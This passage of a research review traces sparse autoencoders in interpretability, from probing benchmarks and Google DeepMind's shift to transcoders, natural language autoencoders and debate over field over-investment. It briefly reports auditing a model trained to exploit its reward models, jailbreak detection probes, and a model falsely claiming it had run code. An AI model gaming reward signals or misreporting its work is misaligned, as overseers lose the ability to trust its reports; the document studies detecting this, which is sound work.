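Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, because the features in their test were independent. But in one respect their test may be harder than the real problem. Compressed sensing compares the number of dimensions with k ln(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the number active at once. Their test had 3,200 features with 20 active, which gives about 102, slightly more than its 100 dimensions. If the layer of Gemma had 73,728 features with 160 active, the result would be about 980,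 far below its 2,304 dimensions. Nobody knows the real numbers for Gemma, so we can't use the failure rates on artificial data to work out what share of its features an autoencoder misses.

### Failure even if superposition is true

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) assumes that the superposition hypothesis is correct and derives a formula for the best solution a standard autoencoder can reach. It proves that this solution recovers the true features when they are extremely sparse. But in general, some features come out too weak and some disappear.

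An autoencoder with three feature directions pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle shows how this can happen. Suppose the first feature has strength 1, the second has strength 0.4 and the third is inactive. Each pair of directions has an overlap of −½, so the encoder computes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the first feature and 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for the second, which the ReLU turns into zero. The autoencoder therefore misses the second feature, even though it has exactly the right direction for it. Interference causes this loss, so it would remain even without shrinkage from the sparsity penalty.

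Cui and colleagues propose giving the coordinates of the activation vector different weights in the reconstruction loss. Coordinates that seem monosemantic get weights near 1, and polysemantic ones get smaller weights. This narrows the gap between rebuilding the activations and recovering the features. But in a real model, the researchers must first estimate which coordinates are monosemantic from indirect signs such as variance.

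### Matryoshka autoencoders and dictionaries that need not be unique

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the best-known design for reducing absorption, which trains several nested autoencoders of increasing size. The smallest must reconstruct the activation vector from only the first few latents, the next from a longer list that includes them, and so on.

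The "short" example shows why this helps. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the first group and the latent for "short" is in a later one. On the token "short", the first group must approximate s + t without the later latent. If the S latent is active, the remaining error is t, with a squared length of 1, whereas if it is off, the error is the whole vector, with a squared length of 2. Training therefore favors keeping the S latent active on all S words.

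*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) says that Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption when features form a hierarchy. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that they don't guarantee the same latents across training runs or levels of sparsity. They were also among the designs that recovered only 7 to 9% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' more realistic test, so an autoencoder that avoids absorption can still learn the wrong directions.

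Another response is to give up on finding a unique list. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. This is reasonable for exploring a model. If a latent suggests an explanation of some behavior and an experiment confirms it, it doesn't matter much whether another run would have found the same latent. Shi and colleagues similarly grade claims about features, from being present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. The strongest claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behavior.

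A useful but arbitrary dictionary can't provide the complete inventory of features that Elhage and colleagues wanted for safety. If an auditor finds no latent for some kind of deception, the model may have no such feature, or training the autoencoder with a different seed might have revealed it. Combining runs can help. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those that reappeared most reliably, and briefly trained the resulting autoencoder. It was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. But the sparsity penalty favors absorption in every run, so a latent that always reappears can miss the same cases each time.

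## Tests of usefulness and the shift of effort, 2025 to 2026

A dictionary of latents could still be useful even if it is neither unique nor complete. In 2025, several teams tested this by comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks. At least one large laboratory changed its research plans because of the results, although most of the tasks involved properties that researchers had named in advance.

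### 113 datasets and five baselines

In February 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether latents make better probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, saved the last token's activation vector in layer 20, and trained probes to answer the question.

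The autoencoder probes used Gemma Scope to convert each vector into latent values, then applied logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts. The five baselines, which worked on the original vectors, were logistic regression, logistic regression on the vectors' principal components, a method that copies the answers of the most similar examples, a combination of decision trees, and a small neural network.

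The score was the *AUC*, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" text above a randomly chosen "no" text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoders would help someone who already had the other tools. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the autoencoder probes added. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding the probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. An extra option can lower the test score because a probe can score best on the validation data by luck.

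This result didn't surprise them, since an autoencoder loses some information and a probe with enough data can find a good direction by itself. They expected latents to help more under difficult conditions, because a handful of meaningful latents leaves a probe less room to learn accidents of the data. They tried four:

- Scarce data, with as few as 2 training examples.
- Unbalanced data, in which "yes" texts made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the examples.
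- Wrong labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- Changed inputs, such as texts translated into another language after training.

When data was scarce or unbalanced, adding the autoencoder probes made no meaningful difference on average at any setting. In the other two conditions, the validation data didn't resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe had no advantage when labels were wrong, and it often did worse than logistic regression on the eight datasets with changed inputs.

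One of those eight tested whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The best latent for the task had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude had worked across many languages, so latents differ in how general they are. You can't tell how general a latent is from a label such as "mentions of living rooms".

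### Early wins and stronger baselines

Several results at first favored the autoencoders. In an October 2024 note, Anthropic reported that probes on latents slightly outperformed ordinary probes. The latent probes used the highest value that each latent reached on any token in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

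But the baselines still used only the last token. Anthropic's comparison had given its baseline the highest value of each coordinate across tokens, which helps little if single coordinates have no meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline with two learned directions, one to weight the tokens and another to detect the property. Once both methods could use either the last token or the whole text, the autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7%. The paper says this test covered 60 datasets, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so a few datasets made most of the difference.

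Logistic regression could also expose problems in the data that sparse autoencoder latents revealed. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset labeled as correct. Three language models, voting on 1,000 of the sentences, disagreed with 25% of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression flagged the mislabeled sentences too. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation revealed that AI-written texts tended to end with a period and human ones with a space. Logistic regression, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation.

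The grammar latent's one remaining advantage was on the mislabeled sentences, where it was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, perhaps because a single latent has little capacity to learn the mistakes in its training labels. Across all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate.

Across eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probing scores trended slightly upward with newer designs. The trend was not statistically significant, and the improvement was considerably smaller than the variation in scores. Designers had mostly worked on rebuilding activations more accurately with fewer active latents, and this progress apparently didn't carry over to probing.

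This study is limited evidence for two reasons. First, it used one layer for every dataset, and a property that a few latents represent clearly in layer 10 may be spread over many by layer 20. This would hurt a probe limited to 16 latents more than one that reads the whole vector. Second, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of the model's features might give a probe only a small advantage. They describe their work as one carefully tested data point, not a general critique of sparse autoencoders.

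### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar comparison on one safety-relevant task, detecting when a user asks a chat model for something harmful. They were mainly interested in prompts unlike those in the training data. They expected a probe using only a few latents to learn the essential concepts and ignore accidental patterns.

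The training set combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another, about 4,000 in total. Some harmful requests included a *jailbreak*, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only how many words it had. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other collections and used different tricks, including new jailbreaks and requests to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

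An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Autoencoder probes that used a single latent couldn't even fit the training data. Those that used about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

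Part of the problem was that the autoencoders' reconstructions left out some information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructions had an AUC about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original vectors for familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar prompts, it ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe trained on the original vectors. Smith and colleagues also considered that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect autoencoder might need many latents for it. Accidental patterns may also have their own latents, in which case using few latents wouldn't filter them out.

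The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the data, a benefit the scores don't measure. Early in the project, one of the best latents for separating the two collections seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could do well by detecting questions instead of harm. The team removed this and other differences before the final comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues doubted they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, although Kantamneni and colleagues had shown that a linear probe can reveal such patterns.

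### What Google DeepMind decided

The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work on understanding and improving the autoencoders themselves. It kept them as a tool and said it might return to this research if it found an important and workable direction. It planned to move to comparing models before and after training, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason in writing before they answer.

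Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result would not have been enough on its own to make them change direction. They also cited the sparse-probing study and negative results on steering and on removing dangerous knowledge from models. Apollo Research had found that linear probes outperformed autoencoder probes at detecting deception. No single failure was decisive, but the team thought that if autoencoders were a major advance, it should have been easier to find tasks where they outperformed other methods. The team also had doubts about related methods such as transcoders.

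This reasoning is sound for tasks where someone can name a property and collect examples of it. Linear probes take little compute, and on this task they left almost no room for improvement. But both comparisons began with labeled examples, so neither measured how well an autoencoder finds something that nobody has thought to label.

### Finding what nobody had named

Kantamneni and colleagues listed three earlier successes, all from 2024. In one, researchers used latents to identify bias in a classifier and remove it. In another, researchers found undesirable features in a preference model, which scores a language model's answers during training. In the third, deleting latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labeled examples were scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues called these results promising, but noted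 that each concerned a single case and that some had weak baselines.

Auditing is a more natural use of sparse autoencoders, because auditors don't know in advance what they are looking for. In March 2025, Anthropic reported a test in which researchers had given a model a hidden objective: to get high scores from the systems that rate its answers, including by exploiting their known flaws. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders along with tests of behavior and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Autoencoders can evidently contribute to an audit, but the test doesn't show that they were necessary, because the successful teams also had the training data.

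Comparing a model before and after training is another way to search for the unexpected. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes *crosscoders*, introduced in 2024, which use one set of latents to represent several models or layers. In a crosscoder that compares two models, each latent has one direction for each model. If a latent's direction for the original model is near zero in length, the latent may represent something that training added.

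Shrinkage can make a feature look new in a crosscoder when training only strengthened it. Suppose a feature has strength 0.08 before training and 1 after. With λ = 0.2, the sparsity penalty lowers each value by 0.1, but not below zero, so the crosscoder represents them as 0 and 0.9.

OpenAI made a similar comparison with an ordinary sparse autoencoder in June 2025. Its researchers had trained GPT-4o to give bad advice on one narrow subject, and the model then misbehaved on unrelated subjects too. They looked for latents that had become more active and found one that responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activation made the original model misbehave, and reducing it made the retrained model behave better. This is stronger evidence than a convincing label, because the researchers found the latent without naming the concept first and then showed that it affected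 the behavior they wanted to explain. A difference in means between the two models' activations might also have changed the behavior, but it would not have come with passages suggesting what the direction represents.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Anthropic kept sparse dictionaries but began using them to reconstruct a model's computations. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model and doesn't show how one latent leads to another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky and Chlenski, 2024) explains that a typical latent combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Tracing one latent's effect on another means accounting for all those neurons, whose behavior depends on the rest of the text.

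A transcoder avoids this by replacing the neuron layer. It reads the layer's input x and learns to predict the layer's output y:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

ŷ = W_d f + b_d

Training reduces ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty. An autoencoder has almost the same equations, but its target is its own input. With a transcoder in each layer, the direct effect of an earlier latent i on a later latent j is simple to calculate:

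effect = fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the direction that latent i writes and eⱼ is the direction that latent j reads. If latent i has the value 2 and the dot product is 0.5, latent i adds 1 to the input of latent j.

In March 2025, Anthropic used this idea to build attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its *cross-layer transcoders* let a latent read from one layer and write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a feature that persists through several layers doesn't need a new latent in each. A graph covers a single prompt and includes only the latents active on it. If 200 latents are active in each of two layers, there are at most 40,000 connections between them, compared with trillions between two full dictionaries. The graph leaves out most interference weights because they connect inactive latents.

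In the best-known example, Claude had to finish a rhyming couplet. Before it started the second line, latents for possible last words, including "rabbit", were active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line ending in another rhyme. Because they intervened in the original model, they could test the planning shown in the graph without having to trust the transcoder.

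The graphs are built with the model's attention patterns held fixed, so they don't show why attention layers move information where they do. They also leave unexplained whatever the transcoders failed to predict, which appears as error terms. Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because transcoders also learn sparse dictionaries, they can split or absorb features as autoencoders do. Parameter decomposition, which divides up the model's weights, is partly an attempt to avoid such dictionaries.

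### The laboratories in late 2026

Google DeepMind's team moved further from its original program in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It recommends that researchers choose a measurable task and start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, adding complexity only when these fail. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented case studies behind the change. In one, on Claude Sonnet, simple steering did better than more complex methods.

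The same team was doing less research on sparse autoencoders but still produced them for others to use. That month it released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models.

At Anthropic, the *system cards* that accompany new models show which methods its researchers chose for examining a model before release:

| Date | Model | Methods used on the model's internals |
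|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Activation oracles, attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder latents |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Sparse autoencoder latents, directions for emotions, activation verbalizers |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Natural language autoencoders |

In the February card, Anthropic called its use of these methods an experiment with "practical tools for investigating model behavior". According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, researchers trained an autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Mythos Preview and calculated which latents mattered most to the model's output. The latents had labels such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These labels warrant the same caution as "treacherous turns" did in 2024.

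*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which produce sentences in place of latents. One language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The two models are trained together, with a reward for accurate reconstruction. Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, was also first author on the sparse-probing study.

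Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs had taught it a great deal, but that trained researchers still had to interpret the results. The new method removes some of that work. Like a sparse autoencoder, it needs no labels and can bring up a concept that nobody asked about. But it doesn't produce a fixed list of features that someone could check for completeness.

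Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes how the company used the method. A version of Claude read transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, along with descriptions of the model's activations, and looked for differences between what the model wrote and what it seemed to represent. In one transcript, the model had rewritten the computer opponent for a browser game and wrote that one strategy won "in my runs". This was false, because the model had no way to run code. The descriptions of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which is some evidence that the model also represented the claim as false. Such evidence helps distinguish a lie from a mistake.

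Natural language autoencoders, like sparse autoencoders, have no ground truth to be checked against. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* calls descriptions "plausible" or "implausible" instead of true or false, because nobody knows the correct description of the underlying computation. Accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is correct. If the model that writes the descriptions always described recipes as texts about dogs, and texts about dogs as recipes, the model that rebuilds the vectors could learn to reverse the swap and rebuild every vector correctly.

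The September card's section on the model's internals doesn't mention sparse autoencoders, but Anthropic had not dropped them. A June 2026 update from Anthropic called them "a valuable tool" and presented a new variant, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder. They may be missing from the card only because sentences were more convenient than latents for an automated investigator.

Public tools changed in a similar way. Neuronpedia added natural language autoencoders in May 2026, and Lin and Chanin's (2026) post about them, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, also announced more sparse autoencoders. By August, the site listed natural language autoencoders and a tool for tracing circuits alongside its pages for steering and for evaluating sparse autoencoders.

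Research on sparse autoencoders continued outside the large companies. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, from July 2026, uses sparse autoencoder latents as a common set of measurements for auditing several models. In their September survey, Shi and colleagues find that recovered features support useful detection and intervention "in particular settings". Lamsiyah and colleagues, in an October survey, cite work that uses autoencoders to find documents in search systems, study how models follow instructions, and reduce the effect of misleading documents on a model's answers.

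## Whether the superposition story drew too much effort to sparse autoencoders

When Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, Smith and colleagues speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them. They wrote that the large investment had made most sense while people could hope that the method would transform everything else they wanted to do with interpretability. That hope had faded by 2025, but this doesn't mean the effort was a mistake at the time.

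### Judging a bet by what people knew

Over-investment here means more effort than the evidence at the time justified. Disappointing results alone don't show over-investment, because an attempt can be worth making even if it will probably fail. Suppose a team has a 20% chance of making a method work, and success would save the field 100 researcher-years. The expected gain is 20 researcher-years, so an attempt that takes five is worth making.

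Each additional team also adds less than the one before. If ten teams each have an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An eleventh team adds only about 2 percentage points, worth two researcher-years, but takes five. With these invented numbers, only the first seven teams are worth the researcher time. If all the teams rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being wrong, no number of teams can raise the chance of success above 50%. So researchers could have been right to take up sparse autoencoders and still have put too many people on them.

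Interpretability is a tiny field, so the complaint is about how its researchers divided their time. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people as the work of making AI more capable. The page still favors a foundation spending a billion dollars on interpretability.

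The charge combines three claims: that the explanations of superposition caused the turn to sparse autoencoders, that they hid assumptions that should have made people more cautious, and that researchers neglected better options. Any of these could be true without the others.

### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, who writes a series of posts on interpretability from an engineer's point of view, criticized the work while excitement was still high. On May 5, 2024, he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders, each with a probability. After *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out later that month, he judged in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) that three had come true. For example, Anthropic had shown that the method might be useful for a safety task, but had not used it to match other methods at finding and removing a harmful behavior.

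For a prediction with probability q, Casper gave the paper 1 − q points if it came true and −q points if it didn't. The total was −0.74, because three predictions came true and his probabilities summed to 3.74, so the paper did slightly worse than he expected. For the charge of over-investment, the score matters less than how well he predicted the individual results. He had given more than 50% to everything that happened and less than 50% to everything that didn't. An informed outsider could see in advance that the paper would probably not show an advantage over simpler methods.

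Casper praised the experiments but objected to the handpicked examples, the lack of baselines and the failure to mention the interpretability illusions that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found. He also disliked the publicity around the paper, and had begun to wonder whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. In a reply to a comment, he said he wanted researchers to start from a fixed list of changes to a model's behavior, try to make them with sparse autoencoders, and compare the results with those of other editing methods. *AxBench* ran a similar comparison the following year, and the latents performed worse than prompting and other simple methods.

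Other commenters thought Casper was too harsh. One argued that it was important to learn whether the method worked on large models, and that independent researchers couldn't run that experiment. They said they would side more with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year on evaluating how robust its approach was. Anthropic's auditing test of March 2025 was arguably such progress within that time, although it didn't show that the successful teams needed their autoencoders.

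### What investors told governments

Casper also blamed the publicity for a false claim in politics. If Anyone Builds It recounts that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote in a 2023 briefing to the US president that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the "black box" problem. The firm repeated this to the UK Parliament, and Martin Casado, one of its general partners, made the same claim at a US Senate forum. More than a dozen people signed the statement, including the programmer John Carmack and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta.

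Nanda and other interpretability researchers publicly rejected the claim. Casado later admitted, when pressed, that it wasn't true. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the statement and called it "clearly incorrect". Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no attempt by the firm or the signers to correct the record with either government.

It is much less clear that explanations of superposition or sparse autoencoders were responsible. The firm didn't name the advances it had in mind, and it had its own reasons for making the claim, which it used to argue that open-source models could be trusted. A commenter told Casper that the error was the firm's, since Anthropic's researchers had said much remained to be done. Casper called this basically fair, but thought statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to such misconceptions. That sentence comes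 from the May 2024 paper, so it can't have influenced a briefing given in 2023. Anthropic's posts about its October 2023 paper are a more plausible source. In any case, the episode shows that some powerful people misunderstood the research, but it is little evidence of whether researchers were working on the wrong things.

### Second thoughts at Google DeepMind

In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda, who had worked on sparse autoencoders himself, called them "a bit of a craze" for most of 2024. He thought the field had focused on them too much, even if the only goal was to discover things nobody had thought to look for. He said making Gemma Scope took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing power as training GPT-3.

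In his December 2025 talk, Nanda said his team had spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve some mediocre measures of how well an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations in an interpretable way, because those were numbers it could improve. He didn't think he had learned much in those months. Smith and colleagues similarly advised others to do much less "hill-climbing" on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and to study the flaws that made autoencoders fail on practical tasks.

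These statements are more credible because the speakers are criticizing their own work. But they were made in hindsight, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had made the March 2025 post slightly provocative to help shift the field. The post concedes that it is extremely hard to tell a method's fundamental problems from its fixable ones. If that was still hard in 2025, researchers in 2023 can't have known that the problems would last.

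### A bubble and an overcorrection

Garriga-Alonso agrees there was a bubble, but thinks people who now say sparse autoencoders don't work have overcorrected. Autoencoders didn't help at all in his own research, which was on networks small enough to analyze by hand. But he considers them the best attempt so far to split a model's activity into concepts, and believes nobody can fully understand a language model without finding those concepts.

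He also argues that researchers can work around the poor reconstructions, which still explain only about 80% of the variance. When researchers trace how a model produces an answer, they can check whether the error term matters to see whether the autoencoder has missed something relevant. To improve the autoencoders, he suggests letting them use earlier tokens when choosing which latents to activate, or training that choice by reinforcement learning. He thinks the method might start working well if someone found a better account of how models represent concepts than the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

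Most of this is an argument about what to do next. It is compatible with the view, already suggested by the word "bubble", that too many people worked on the method in 2024. People also dispute whether understanding a model requires finding its concepts. Garriga-Alonso mentions that Sharkey's group gave up on sparse autoencoders for theoretical reasons and turned to splitting up a model's weights.

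Nanda described other defenses to 80,000 Hours. Some colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders, which even he finds useful, came from the ambition to understand models completely, and they argue that the same ambition may produce more good tools. He considers this view reasonable but doesn't share it. Others say that a method may need years of development before it beats simple baselines. He said this could be true but is hard to falsify.

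### The toy model as a pattern to repeat

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope to build tools for AI safety from renormalization, which physicists use to describe a system at a coarser scale while keeping track of how much the discarded details matter. They plan to start with a toy model of renormalization and then develop a general tool from it, as researchers went from toy models of superposition to sparse autoencoders.

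An appendix presents that earlier history as a case study. Greenspan and colleagues admire the close connection between theory and experiment, the ideas borrowed from applied mathematics, and the aim from the start of building tools that could scale. They also praise the work's speed, saying the field went from the toy-model paper to adopting sparse autoencoders in under a year. The first trial on a language model came only three months after the toy-model paper, but Anthropic's own paper on sparse autoencoders came 13 months after it, and the craze that Nanda describes came later still.

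The appendix lists the faults just as directly. The linear representation hypothesis is only approximate. "Interpretable" and "monosemantic" mean different things, although people often substitute one for the other. Sparse autoencoders don't give a unique or complete list of features, and nothing guarantees that their latents match the model's own computations. The word "feature" also changed meaning, from a known property of the input in the toy models to a direction that an autoencoder has learned in work on autoencoders.

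The speed and the faults are probably connected. Researchers moved quickly partly because they went from known features to learned directions before anyone had shown that the two were the same kind of thing. Greenspan and colleagues hope to reduce this risk by testing their tools on artificial data with a known hierarchy.

One success is also weak evidence for a research strategy. A fair test would count the toy models that produced nothing useful, and Nanda warned beginners in 2022 that several such projects had failed. The case study also leaves out Yun and colleagues' work on BERT, which came before the theory that supposedly led to the tool.

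### Did the explanations cause the turn?

There is good evidence that the superposition hypothesis set the field's research agenda. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge took their problem from Anthropic's work on superposition. In July 2024, Olah wrote in Anthropic's updates that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata recalled in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that well-known examples of polysemantic neurons had convinced him and much of the field that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. He says this is why researchers stopped studying networks directly and began training second models, such as sparse autoencoders, to untangle them. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, so he was well placed to know, but he is describing events from years earlier in an essay that argues against the idea.

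Other causes could have produced the turn to sparse autoencoders, and the earlier neglect of dictionary learning helps to test them. Researchers had applied sparse dictionaries to word embeddings and to a transformer by 2021, and Lamsiyah and colleagues point to a 2018 precedent on sentence embeddings, but none of this work started a movement in AI safety.

| Possible cause | Dictionary learning on BERT, 2021 | Sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2024 |
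|---|---|---|
| Prestige | LeCun was the senior author | Anthropic, then Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Low cost | Two days on one consumer graphics card | Under an hour for small models; free autoencoders for larger ones from 2024 |
| A number to improve | Reconstruction error and sparsity | Reconstruction error and sparsity |
| Lack of alternatives that scaled | Yes | Yes |
| Readable examples in a public browser | Yes | Yes |
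| A popular explanation of why models need more directions than dimensions | No | Yes |
| A stated purpose in AI safety | No | Yes |
| Mentors and courses that taught it | No | Yes, mostly from late 2023 |
| Wide public interest in language models | Little | A great deal |

Prestige, low cost, a measurable loss, a lack of alternatives and readable examples were all present in 2021, so they weren't enough by themselves. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that even Facebook's AI laboratory, where LeCun worked, didn't continue its own "amazing line of research". But these causes may have had an effect once others were present. For example, hundreds of people can work on improving a measurable loss, but only after they have decided that the method matters.

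The explanation changed, but so did the safety purpose, the mentoring and the public interest. The safety purpose is especially hard to separate from the explanation because Elhage and colleagues presented both in the same paper. Nanda said the field is also popular because some interpretability researchers are good at marketing, while most people in AI safety are not. He also called the subject an "enormous nerd snipe", meaning a problem that clever people find too fascinating to leave alone.

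Without the illustrated toy models, Anthropic would probably still have tried dictionary learning, because its team already believed in superposition and had built SoLU to reduce it. Researchers outside the company would have had less reason to try sparse autoencoders in late 2022, and might have waited for Anthropic's results. Once those results were out, with a browser anyone could explore, the method would probably have spread anyway. Though a single comparison can't establish it, I think the explanations made the turn to sparse autoencoders happen sooner and drew in more outsiders, while the results, mentors and free tools did more to determine how big it became in 2024.

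### Did they hide assumptions?

The papers were mostly open about their assumptions. Elhage and colleagues, for example, were frank about the limits of their toy models. Heap and colleagues' study of random networks alarmed some readers, but a commenter on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that Anthropic had already published a random-network control in 2023.

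But many people encountered the research in a shorter form. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he assumes 95% of people never read past the first post of a Twitter thread, so they miss any caveats that don't fit there. Demonstrations also leave out caveats. He said people who saw Golden Gate Claude had no way of knowing whether a Statue of Liberty Claude would have worked equally well.

Experts missed some assumptions too. Because "feature" had two meanings, it was easy to talk about an autoencoder's latents as if they were the model's own units. Cammarata's essay raises a more basic problem. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks that the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. *Zoom In* had considered and rejected the idea that the neuron responded to a shared look.

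Cammarata also reports that ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's design, with no change in its size or training data, make at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. If so, the confusing neurons in the original came mainly from flaws in its architecture. This would weaken one of the main links between the toy models and real networks, because Elhage and colleagues had cited the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1's later layers as something superposition could explain.

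The claim is new, and experts disagree about it. The news report quotes one researcher calling the essay the most important AI paper of the year, while Chris Potts of Stanford thinks it is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Money is also at stake, because Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that has discussed an acquisition or partnership with OpenAI. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in his work. Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, language models also have a residual stream, which has no neurons to read.

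### Were better options neglected?

Researchers had alternatives to sparse autoencoders. One was causal interpretability, in which researchers test explanations by changing a model's internal states. Potts wrote a rap, annotated in Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone*, about a feud between its advocates and advocates of sparse autoencoders. Linear probes predated mechanistic interpretability, and steering with a difference in means required no autoencoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a recent test of making a Llama model answer in a chosen language. A difference in means scored 84.5 when calculated on the original activations and 42.3 on latents. The two methods used different layers, which may account for part of the gap.

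So researchers had better options, and cheap ones, for detecting or producing something they could already name. The case that sparse autoencoders drew too much effort is much weaker when the goal is to find things nobody has named. Probes need a label to start from, and principal component analysis and similar tools gave less readable directions, at least in early layers. Nanda described one success at finding unnamed things to 80,000 Hours. Given newspaper headlines and data on which ones people clicked, a method based on sparse autoencoders produced better explanations than existing methods did, and it was faster and cheaper.

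Reading neurons directly may be the neglected option for discovery. Aryaman Arora, Wu and colleagues found in 2026 that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoders do. But in 2023, the best comparison was the blind rating in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which strongly favored autoencoder latents over neurons, so researchers who dropped neurons then were following the evidence they had.

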